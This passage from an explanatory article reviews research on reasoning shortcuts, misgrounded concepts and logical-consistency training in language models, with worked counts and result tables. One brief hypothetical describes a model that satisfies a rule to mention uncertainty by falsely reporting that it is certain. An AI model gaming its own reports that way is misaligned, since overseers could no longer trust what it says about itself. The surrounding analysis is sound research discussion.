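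To test consistency as well, the team asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The paper doubles its classification and consistency error rates so that guessing scores 1. The table converts them back to ordinary error rates.

| Model | Classified wrongly | Failed to write an example | Disagreed with itself |
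|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 6.5% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as wrong, which fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then identified the word as not rhyming. Since GPT-4o could identify what rhymed, this isn't a misgrounding of "rhyme". It seems to be a failure to apply the concept when writing.

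DeepSeek-R1 is more relevant to the analogy with shortcuts because it failed to write a suitable example 39% of the time but classified its own examples inconsistently only 2% of the time. A model with a stable but wrong concept would produce that pattern, because it would classify its own wrong examples as correct. But the writing task imposed extra constraints, such as the number of players in a game, so R1 may often have had the right concept and missed a constraint. Experts could distinguish between these explanations by judging the examples from the consistency test.

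The team also tried an automated version of the test using questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them, and then grade its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then disagreed with its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins, but that holds only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstood concept, and the test would also include disagreements caused by a slip in counting generations.

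The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study has no human baseline and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This objection seriously weakens the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers, because the paper supports that claim only with selected examples. The post also criticises the paper for doubling some scores, but it wrongly halves the writing and editing scores, which the paper hadn't doubled. Its author still sees the results as some evidence that language models generalise poorly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

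The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its exact rates are weak evidence about the best current models. Other researchers have since found similar gaps with different tests. In *CORE* (2025), models that had failed a mathematics exercise could usually still recite the definition of the concept it tested. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. Help in the prompt or further training narrowed such gaps, so some failures occurred because the model didn't use a concept it already had.

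Models can also accept wrong definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that every model tested accepted 69 falsified definitions. In one falsified definition, a standby component takes over "when a failure occurs", which omits the requirement that the failure be in the primary component. A reasoning model supplied the missing condition itself and accepted the definition. Its concept may have been correct, but the definition didn't express it. Checking a model's concepts by showing it definitions could therefore miss real differences in wording.

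These gaps mean that definitions constrain use less than the case for an open vocabulary assumes. But the gaps are poor evidence of shortcuts, because most of the failures are wrong answers that an ordinary test can catch.

### Words that work for the model but not for people

People can compare a model's use of an ordinary word with its human meaning. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead taught a model new words and asked it what they meant.

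They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each training prompt contained a question and a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Training made responses with a chosen property, such as flattery, more likely and the model's usual responses less likely. For each of seven properties, they used 2,100 training examples and tested the word on 100 new questions.

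To find out what a new word meant to the model, Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms and asked it open questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. A second model condensed the answers to the open questions into a single instruction. The team then replaced the new word with the instruction or a synonym and checked whether the replacement had the same effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the distance between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each replacement covered. A score above 100% means the responses went further than the examples.

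| Property of the responses | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Gemma's descriptions of the words often worked nearly as well as the words themselves, although nobody had trained it to describe them. One exception was the word for frequent use of "like", which Gemma followed almost perfectly but couldn't describe well. This is the reverse of defining a concept correctly but failing to apply it.

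The description of the "wrong" word scored higher than the word itself, but it doesn't seem to mean the same thing. It was an instruction to give a random word or string of characters, refuse to engage, or make spelling mistakes. The training examples were supposed to be incorrect answers, not gibberish. Gibberish can also score high for wrongness, so a different concept could pass the test, much as a shortcut passes a test that checks only answers.

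In an informal early experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median response of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they change a model's behaviour in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer took Gemma a quarter of the way to flattery. A "detailed" answer, which most people would expect to be long, was slightly shorter than usual.

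Some of the odd synonyms may be left over from the training setup rather than part of what the new words came to mean. Each new embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the "short" word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and those for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single". This doesn't obviously explain "lack". The odd phrasing of "a lack answer" doesn't fully explain its effect either, because "a record answer" had no effect on the number of sentences.

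Gemma may still understand "lack" in "a lack of money". People have no settled meaning for "a lack answer", so the model's reading of it contradicts little that it learned from ordinary text. An open vocabulary allows endless such combinations, and the many ordinary uses that fix a common word's meaning may not determine what it means in them. Testing a second model might not expose the difference either, as the effect on Gemini shows.

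Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a property that has no everyday name: being more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger Gemini model. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in its prompt instead. They could check this by computing the probabilities, but a person reading the responses would struggle to say what they had in common.

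In all these experiments, people chose what each new word should mean, and Gemma could read the words but not write them. If a model coined a word, no training examples would define it. People would have to rely on the model's behaviour and its description of the word. That description might leave out most of the meaning, as it did for "like", or pass the test while meaning something else, as it did for "wrong".

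## What changes when there is no explicit knowledge base?

Even when researchers agree on what a model's words should mean, the counting formula still requires K, the rule that turns concepts into answers. Nobody writes this rule for a language model. The model learns what a red light is and that cars stop at red lights from the same text, so it could get the rule wrong as well as the concept.

Strictly speaking, a model without a fixed knowledge base K can't have a reasoning shortcut. The underlying problem remains, though, because a wrong rule can make up for a wrong concept, so many more combinations of concepts and rules fit the same answers.

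### Counting wrong concepts and wrong rules together

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that learn their inference layer. In the resulting failures, called joint reasoning shortcuts, the concepts, the rule, or both may be wrong.

Before defining failure, they have to define success, which is harder here because nobody has named the concepts. One model may detect pedestrians with its first concept and another with its second, and a value of 1 may mean "present" in one model and "absent" in the other. Bortolotti and colleagues accept any such reordering or renaming, as long as the rule reverses it before computing the answer:

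α(g) = ψ(P(g))

β(c) = β*( P⁻¹( ψ⁻¹(c) ) )

Here P changes the order of the concepts, ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one, and β* is the true rule. A model that satisfies both equations has the intended semantics. If a model fits the training answers perfectly without satisfying them, it has a joint reasoning shortcut. The count now runs over pairs of a concept map and a rule:

number of joint shortcuts = Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in supp(G) } − C

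C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. If the result is zero, every model that fits perfectly has the intended semantics, as long as its inference layer can't gain by spreading probability over several concepts.

The XOR task from the first section has 256 concept maps and 16 possible rules, since a rule can give either answer to each of the four reported combinations. Suppose a rule answers 1 for k of the four combinations and 0 for the rest. To fit this rule, the extractor must send each of the two true combinations whose XOR is 1 to one of those k, and each of the other two to one of the remaining 4 − k. So k² × (4 − k)² maps fit the rule.

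| Combinations for which the rule answers 1 | Rules of this type | Maps that fit each rule | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | | 168 |

The two concepts can be ordered in two ways, and the values of each can be named in two ways, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairs have the intended semantics. The other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the knowledge base K fixes the rule.

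Of these 160 pairs, 72 use a rule such as AND or OR, which outputs 1 for one or three of the combinations. Another 64 use a rule that copies or reverses a single concept, so the extractor must have computed the XOR itself. The last 24 use XOR or its negation with the wrong concepts.

The total of 160 makes the change look somewhat larger than it is, because some pairs differ only in how the rule treats combinations that the extractor never outputs. If we count pairs that differ only in this way as one, 84 fit, and 76 of those are shortcuts.

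### When a new name is harmless

One of the eight acceptable XOR solutions reverses the first concept and outputs 1 when the two concepts agree. A car could similarly label red lights "green" and green lights "red", then drive on when the label is "red", and it would still obey every traffic light. If the concepts started without names, an engineer could watch which lights triggered each one and label them correctly.

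When K fixes the names, renaming is an error, because someone has already decided what C1 means and may use it in another rule, as in the ambulance example. Three of the 15 fixed-rule shortcuts for XOR only rename the concepts or their values, and the looser definition would accept all three.

A language model learns its rules, but its words already have public meanings. A passenger who reads "the light is red" will take it to mean red, even if the model has learned a rule that compensates for using the word differently. The model therefore has the larger set of possible solutions, and those solutions are judged by the stricter standard.

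| XOR task, all four combinations seen | Pairs that fit | Acceptable | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and names fixed | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Rule learned, names free | 168 | 8 | 160 |
| Rule learned, names public | 168 | 1 | 167 |

The last row extends the theory to public names and is not a count from the preprint. It applies to what a model writes. Features inside the network have no public names until a researcher assigns them, so the looser standard suits them better.

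The difference can be much larger. If a model learns to add handwritten digits and reads each digit with the same extractor, it could permute the digit labels in any of 10! = 3,628,800 ways and adjust its addition table to match. All of these solutions have the intended semantics. But a language model that called every 3 a "7" would give the wrong number when someone asked it to read out a phone number containing a 3.

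The linguistic prior makes some of these pairs of concepts and rules less likely than others. A model learns from ordinary text both which lights people call red and which lights cars stop at, so the prior can make unusual rules less likely as well as unusual concepts.

### What models learn when nobody supplies the rule

Bortolotti and colleagues compared two tasks that use the same pairs of handwritten digits. The model has to output the sum of the digits in one task, and only whether the sum is odd or even in the other.

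The sum task has no joint shortcuts if the model reads each digit separately. If the model merged 3 and 4, for example, the rule would have to give the same answer for 3 + 1 and 4 + 1. The parity task allows the model to merge digits such as 3 and 5, which always have the same effect on the answer.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for answers, concepts and rules, in that order. The rule score comes from applying each rule to the true digits. DeepProbLog received the correct rule in advance, and the others had to learn one.

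| Model | Sum | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 98 / 99 / – | 99 / 43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilistic logic | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |

On the sum task, most models learned good concepts and a good rule from answers alone. Shortcuts are therefore not inevitable without K, provided the answers carry enough information. However, the team matched the model's concepts to the true digits before scoring them, so a model could score 99 while giving sevens a label other than "7".

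On the parity task, the same models answered well even though their concepts were poor. An extractor that reports every even digit as one digit and every odd digit as another would identify 20% of the digits correctly and have an F1 score of about 7, the same as both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning. If they did this, their rules would have been trained on only four of the 100 possible digit pairs, which may explain why the rules did no better than guessing when given the true digits.

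The team attributes this merging to simplicity bias, a tendency to learn a simpler solution when one fits. The merging also occurred in DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule but scored only 43 on concepts. Results were similar with pictures of coloured 3D shapes, where a concept bottleneck model scored 99 on answers, 19 on concepts and 1 on the rule.

In a further test, the team removed every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second from the parity training data. A model can fit the remaining pairs by assigning 1 to odd digits and 0 to even digits, then subtracting the second value from the first. This gives 0 for two odd or two even digits, and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For the removed pairs, it gives −1 instead of the correct answer, 1.

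| Help in training | Answers, familiar pairs | Answers, even digit first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Correct answers for the true digits, given to the rule | 99 | 1 |
| Concept labels | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

A score of 1 on the missing pairs is far worse than guessing, so the concept bottleneck model had learned something systematically wrong, as the subtraction example predicts. Supervising the rule alone didn't help, and concept labels alone helped only a little. The model needed both kinds of supervision to give good answers on the missing pairs. Even then, its rule scored only 69 when given the true digits for those pairs.

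Other familiar remedies helped little in the parity task. Bortolotti and colleagues used a reconstruction penalty, encouraged models to use all the concept values, and applied contrastive learning, which trained models to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Contrastive learning reduced merging, but none of the three methods improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. Every model already processed each digit separately, the restriction that had eliminated shortcuts in the three-bit XOR experiment.

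The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of digits. In the parity task with four digits, there are 63 shortcuts under a fixed rule and about 111,000 under a learned one. With eight digits, there are about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰. (The preprint gives the ranges as 0 to 4 and 0 to 8, but its counts match four and eight digits.) Again, most of the increase from learning the rule comes from rules that differ only in cases that never come up. Counting such rules as one leaves about 127 joint shortcuts with four digits and 4.2 million with eight.

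Small neural networks trained from scratch produced all these results, and the preprint leaves the extension to large language models for future work.

### Training a language model to obey rules

Some developers do write down rules for a language model to obey. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter question-answering model to be consistent with a set of implications, such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal."

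The method takes the model's probability of answering "yes" to "Is a daffodil a flower?", written p, and to the corresponding question about being mortal, written q. The model breaks the rule only if it believes the first statement and rejects the second. Treating the two answers as independent, the probability of this is p(1 − q). The training loss, known as the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

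loss = −log( 1 − p(1 − q) )

The rules and facts came from BeliefBank, a dataset with 2,224 implications. Training used 1,072 labelled facts about seven subjects, and testing used 12,636 facts about 85 others. In the main comparison, the model was trained only on facts that appear in the "if" part of a rule, so it had to learn the rest from the rules. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose "if" part the model labels true.

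| Method | Factual F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81 | 83 |
| Original model with an external logic solver | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts | 3 | 72 |
| Fine-tuning with the semantic loss | 96 | 99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did so badly because about 90% of the facts were negative (a daffodil is not a bird, for example), and the model learned to label almost everything false. It still scored 72 on consistency, so a model can be fairly consistent even when it has learned very few facts. The new loss helped most when facts were scarce. With 75% of all the facts used for training, ordinary fine-tuning matched the new loss on consistency and was slightly better on factual accuracy.

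Calanzone and colleagues checked the model's yes-or-no answers for truth and consistency. This tests how the model applies "flower" to things it knows by name, but not whether it would recognise a flower from a picture or an unfamiliar description.

Rules alone would only weakly constrain even the names. If "flower" and "tree" appeared only in rules, and the same rules applied to both, a model could swap the two words everywhere without breaking any rule. The labelled facts prevent that. A 2025 follow-up, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, combined several types of constraint, including negation, but it too evaluated factual accuracy and consistency, not grounding.

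The loss also works the same way whether a rule is good or bad. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) uses a related method to make a language model's text less toxic, and warns that the same method could make it more toxic.

### Obeying a rule by avoiding it

"If P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a model can satisfy the rule without learning anything about Q by always predicting that P is false. The semantic loss rewards this as much as learning the intended lesson. In the table, the model initially assigns a fairly high probability to a daffodil being a flower and a low probability to it being mortal. The losses use natural logarithms.

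| Probability of "flower", "mortal" | Loss from the rule | Loss from the rule and the fact that it is a flower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 (at the start) | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| 0.9, 0.9 (learns that it is mortal) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1, 0.3 (denies that it is a flower) | 0.07 | 3.51 |

With the rule alone, denying that the daffodil is a flower gives the lowest loss of the three options. Adding the fact that it is a flower changes the loss to −log(pq), which makes denial by far the worst. Calanzone and colleagues add known facts because the loss can otherwise make a model more consistent but less accurate.

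Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested how often this happens. They trained networks to read handwritten digits but removed the labels from every 6, and instead gave the networks the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network could satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by no longer classifying upside-down images as 9.

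| Method | Upside-down 6 not called a 9 | 6 recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

The network trained with the semantic loss avoided the 9s every time and never recognised a 6. Its overall accuracy was about 12 points lower than the ordinary network's. Since about a tenth of the test images are 9s, it may have stopped recognising real 9s too.

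Takemura and Inoue's method ties each of the network's outputs to one statement in the logic program, such as "this image is a 6". They argue that this makes it harder to satisfy a rule by spreading probability over many digits. The method worked well on the first set of handwritten digits, but it recognised only 42.4% of the 6s in a second set. DeepStochLog, an older method, did better on 6s in both sets, so tying outputs to single statements isn't the only way to avoid the problem.

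A language model could fail in a similar way. If developers train it to mention its uncertainty whenever it is uncertain, but rely on its own reports to determine when that is, it could learn to report that it is certain. Any conditional rule needs an independent check of when its condition is true.

The form of a rule also affects how impressive it is for a model to obey it. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the team evaluated pretrained models on logical relations between their word predictions. If every prediction is a coin toss, "if P, then Q" holds 75% of the time, and "exactly one of P and Q" holds 50% of the time. The team therefore subtracts this baseline from the model's result:

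adjusted score = (probability that the rule holds − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A model that satisfies an implication with probability 0.8 gets only 0.2 after the adjustment. Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance, a problem that Richardson and colleagues compare to reasoning shortcuts. They didn't train any models with their constraints, so their results don't show whether such training would cause shortcuts.

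One test involved negation. A word such as "dog" should fit exactly one of "A golden retriever is a ..." and "A golden retriever is not a ...". Twelve models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters did better than the baseline on only 16% to 23% of these examples. These were pretrained models without instruction training, and their next-word predictions may be a poor guide to how they would answer a direct question.

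### Looking for truth through consistency

Contrast-consistent search uses the same relation between a statement and its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without relying on the model's output or on labelled examples.

The method turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and gives each statement a probability. Writing these probabilities as p(yes) and p(no), the loss for one question is

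[ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + min( p(yes), p(no) )²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving both statements 0.5. Together they express a very small K, an XOR whose output is always 1, meaning that exactly one of the two statements is true.

Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' direct answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues had therefore found something closely related to truth in the activations.

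In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the loss can't be the whole reason. Take any feature h that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output

p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, whatever h is.

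With ten questions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers have zero loss. One set is entirely correct, one is entirely wrong, and the other 1,022 mix right and wrong answers. In the terms of shortcut theory, "true" is the concept, and the rule fits almost any grounding of it.

The proof shows what the loss allows a probe to learn, but not what a probe will learn in practice. The usual probe is linear, so it can only find features that a weighted sum of the activations can detect. This restricts the family of learnable maps, and truth might be one of the few prominent features that such a probe can find.

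Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other prominent features to the text. When they ended each film review with one of two irrelevant words, the probes often learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When the text included a character's opinion, the probes tended to predict that opinion. So the good results in the original experiments probably depended on truth being the most prominent feature that fitted the loss. The team expects later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for example in separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

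A later method uses the model's own knowledge to choose between consistent sets of answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels for a whole dataset. It scores a set of labels by

score = a × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where a is a weight. To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it given all the other labelled examples. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities. The contradictions come from simple rules written by people, such as that two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. The two parts need each other, because a model can easily predict the labels if they are all the same.

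The method starts from a few random labels, repeatedly tries changes, and usually keeps those that raise the score. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. On tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on the benchmarks' correct labels.

Mutual predictability rules out many of the arbitrary answers that contrast-consistent search allows. For example, labels based on the number of letters in a question would usually be hard for the model to predict from other examples. But the method favours concepts that are already salient to the model, a limit Wen and colleagues acknowledge. When the intended preference was for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's knowledge singles out that preference. The method also needs many examples in the prompt, which makes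 it hard to use with long texts.

Here the linguistic prior ties the labels to a concept. This works well if the model's concept of a helpful answer matches people's. If the model instead has a coherent but slightly different concept, such as "sounds helpful", nothing in the method favors the intended one. Both concepts could produce labels that are free of contradictions, and the model might predict the labels based on its own concept more easily.

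### Language models that write the rule

Another way to restore K is to have a language model write it. In *Auto-formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 tasks, including driving, sudoku and digit addition. The models translated a description of each task into a logical formula, which the team compared with a correct one.

A formula can be wrong by allowing assignments that the correct formula forbids, or by forbidding assignments that the correct formula allows. The team combined both kinds of error into an F1 score. Averaged over several prompts and output formats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest, at 0.79 out of 1, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 0.71. Models did better with detailed descriptions than with looser ones, so a user still has to know the task well.

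With the best prompt and format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were logically equivalent to the correct ones. Two smaller models failed to produce one for six and seven tasks, respectively. When neuro-symbolic predictors were trained with the usable formulas, their F1 scores were on average within 0.03 of the scores with the correct formulas.

Formulas that allowed too much did little damage, probably because the predictors learned from the data to avoid the forbidden answers. One formula that was too strict allowed only 2% of the valid assignments, and the F1 score fell by 0.11.

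None of this tests grounding, because the prompt gives the model every variable with its name and meaning. For example, the prompt defines "green" as meaning that the traffic light is green, so the model only has to infer how "green" relates to "forward". Bortolotti and colleagues did this to separate writing rules from identifying concepts, and they leave the automatic choice of symbols for future work.

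Choosing the symbols can itself introduce errors. *Logic-of-Thought* (2024) describes a case in which SatLM, a system that uses a language model to translate text into logic for a solver, turned "can" into "abilities" and got its constraints wrong. The solver cannot detect such a mistake because it receives only the symbols, not the original sentence. The paper's method adds the extracted logic to the text and has the language model do the reasoning. In its example, the model used background knowledge that apes are animals to correct an error in the logic.

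Even a perfect formula wouldn't prevent reasoning shortcuts, since they can arise under exactly the right rule, whoever wrote it.

The larger, joint problem returns if training can also change the rule. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) describes a system that works out family relationships from text. A language model extracts relations such as "niece", and some of the initial rules come from a separate source of language-model knowledge. Training then adjusts both the extractor and the rules, with constraints that penalize relations and rules that contradict each other. The pretrained starting points probably keep most words close to their usual meanings, but if training weakened both a relation and the rule that uses it, the errors could cancel out.

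### When shortcut theory applies to a language model

The counting formulas apply to a language model only if four conditions hold, so giving it some rules isn't enough. Somebody has to list the concepts and say what each one should detect. There must be a reference rule, even if the model learns its own. The answer has to depend on the input only through the listed concepts, because otherwise the model can ignore them. Training on the answers has to be able to change what the concepts detect. The table applies these conditions to several ways of using a language model.

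| Use of the language model | Concepts listed | Reference rule | Answer depends only on the concepts | Answers can change the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to extract concepts for a fixed program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned to extract concepts for a fixed program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned together with the rules | Yes | Yes, if someone specifies one | Yes | Yes |
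| Fine-tuned with a logical consistency loss | Yes | Yes | No | No, but the rules can |
| Rewarded for answers after a free chain of thought | No | No | No | Yes |

The formula for a fixed K applies to the second row, and the joint formula applies to the third. To compute a number from either formula, researchers also need to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data.

A developer could move a reasoning model from the last row towards the second by splitting it into two models. One would describe the road using a fixed list of words, and the other would choose the car's action from that description alone. If training changed both models, they could both end up using "red" to mean green.

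Freezing the second model would prevent this, because it would still interpret "red" as people do. Its existing knowledge of traffic rules would act as an unwritten K. But the second model would stop the car for either a pedestrian or a red light, so rewarding the first model for correct decisions still wouldn't teach it to tell the two apart.

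## Does scale favour the intended groundings?

Training that pair of models on more driving frames wouldn't teach them the difference either, because every new frame would reward both readings equally. But people who expect larger language models to have better grounded concepts usually mean something other than more of the same data. "Scale" covers at least three claims:

- More data covers more combinations of concepts, so a misgrounding has more chances to produce a wrong answer.
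- More tasks leave fewer groundings that work for all of them.
- Larger models prefer natural categories, which tend to be the ones people use.

We can use the theory of reasoning shortcuts to test the claims about data and tasks, at least for models trained on answers. The claim about natural categories is about what networks tend to learn, so we need experiments to test it.

### When more data helps

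Even unlimited data from the same task can't remove a reasoning shortcut, because the shortcut already gives the right answer on all of it. Shortcuts depend on how much the answers reveal about the concepts, which is measured by knowledge complexity. This is the number of concept combinations that K rules out given the answer, averaged over the answers in proportion to how often they occur. With two binary concepts the maximum is 3, since at least one of the four combinations must remain possible. Under the driving rule, "go" rules out three combinations but "stop" rules out only one, so if half the frames call for stopping, the complexity is 2. Marconato and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues that whenever the complexity is below its maximum, some extractor makes no errors on the answers while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large.

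More data does help if the task has the right structure. Suppose the same extractor reads each part of the input separately, and K gives a different answer for each value that all the parts might share. Addition meets this condition, because two 3s make 6 and two 5s make 10. XOR fails it, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. For tasks like addition, Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that reducing the error on answers also reduces the error on concepts:

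concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/k)

The exponent k is the number of parts, and it makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. The condition ensures a wrong answer only when the extractor misreads all the parts of such an input in the same way. If it misreads one 3 in ten as a 5, it misreads both 3s in only about one pair in a hundred. The guarantee by itself therefore allows a concept error of around 10% with an answer error of 1%. Addition exposes more errors than the condition requires, because misreading just one of the two 3s also changes the sum. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows roughly as 1/(concept error)^k, so halving the tolerated concept error takes about four times as much data with two digits and 32 times as much with five.

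### Which examples and tasks help

The digit example shows why variety matters more than volume. Suppose a model reads each digit the same way every time and is trained only on 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. It can read 4 as any of the ten digits, which determines how it reads 5, and it can read 2 as any digit from 0 to 5, which determines how it reads 3. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 possible readings, of which 59 are shortcuts. The table shows how various extra examples and tasks would change that number. The examples with 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 and the two extra tasks come from the overview, while the counts and the other examples follow from the same arithmetic.

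| Added to 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| A million more images of the same two sums | 59 |
| 3 + 2 = 5 and 5 + 4 = 9 | 59 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 |
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 |
| 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 |
| A second task: is the first digit larger? | 14 |
| A second task: multiply the digits | 3 |
| Both extra tasks | 0 |

Even new combinations can be useless. Reversing the two sums adds nothing, because addition ignores order. Adding both 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 rules out no more readings than adding one of them, because any reading that gets the original sums and one of these right also gets the other right. But 5 + 5 = 10 has only one solution when both images must get the same reading. That fixes 5, the original sum of 4 and 5 then fixes 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the remaining digits.

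The number of tasks likewise matters less than whether any of them treats the confused concepts differently. The three shortcuts that survive multiplication are the swaps described earlier. Developers could add a hundred more tasks, such as naming the larger digit or the distance between the two, without removing any of these shortcuts, because none of the tasks depends on the order of the digits. Adding one task that asks whether the first digit is larger than the second would remove all three.

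Adding a billion accounts of cars stopping at crossings to a collection of text could similarly fail to separate "pedestrian" from "red light". One sentence about an ambulance that ran a red light but braked for a pedestrian would distinguish the two. Larger collections usually cover more subjects, which is a good reason to expect scale to remove misgroundings. But comparing a small collection with a large one doesn't show whether volume or variety made the difference.

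No collection comes close to covering every combination either. Fifty yes-or-no concepts have about 10^15 combinations, so ten trillion sentences, each showing a different one, would cover less than 1%. A model has to apply what it learned from one combination to others, as the digit reader does when it reads 5 the same way in every sum. The theorems assume this ability or derive it from the architecture, but how a language model generalises is an empirical question.

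### Do better models converge?

If some categories are natural in Lewis's sense, capable models might find them regardless of how they are trained. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of this argument. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one has trained only on images and the other only on text. The hypothesis is that their internal representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which the paper compares to Plato's ideal forms. On this view, images and text reflect the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should end up with a similar representation of it.

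One pressure they propose is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. This applies the task argument to whole representations. If it also held for individual concepts, misgroundings found in only one model would tend to disappear as models improved.

To measure agreement, researchers take a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many items appear in both lists:

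score for one item = number of shared neighbours ÷ k

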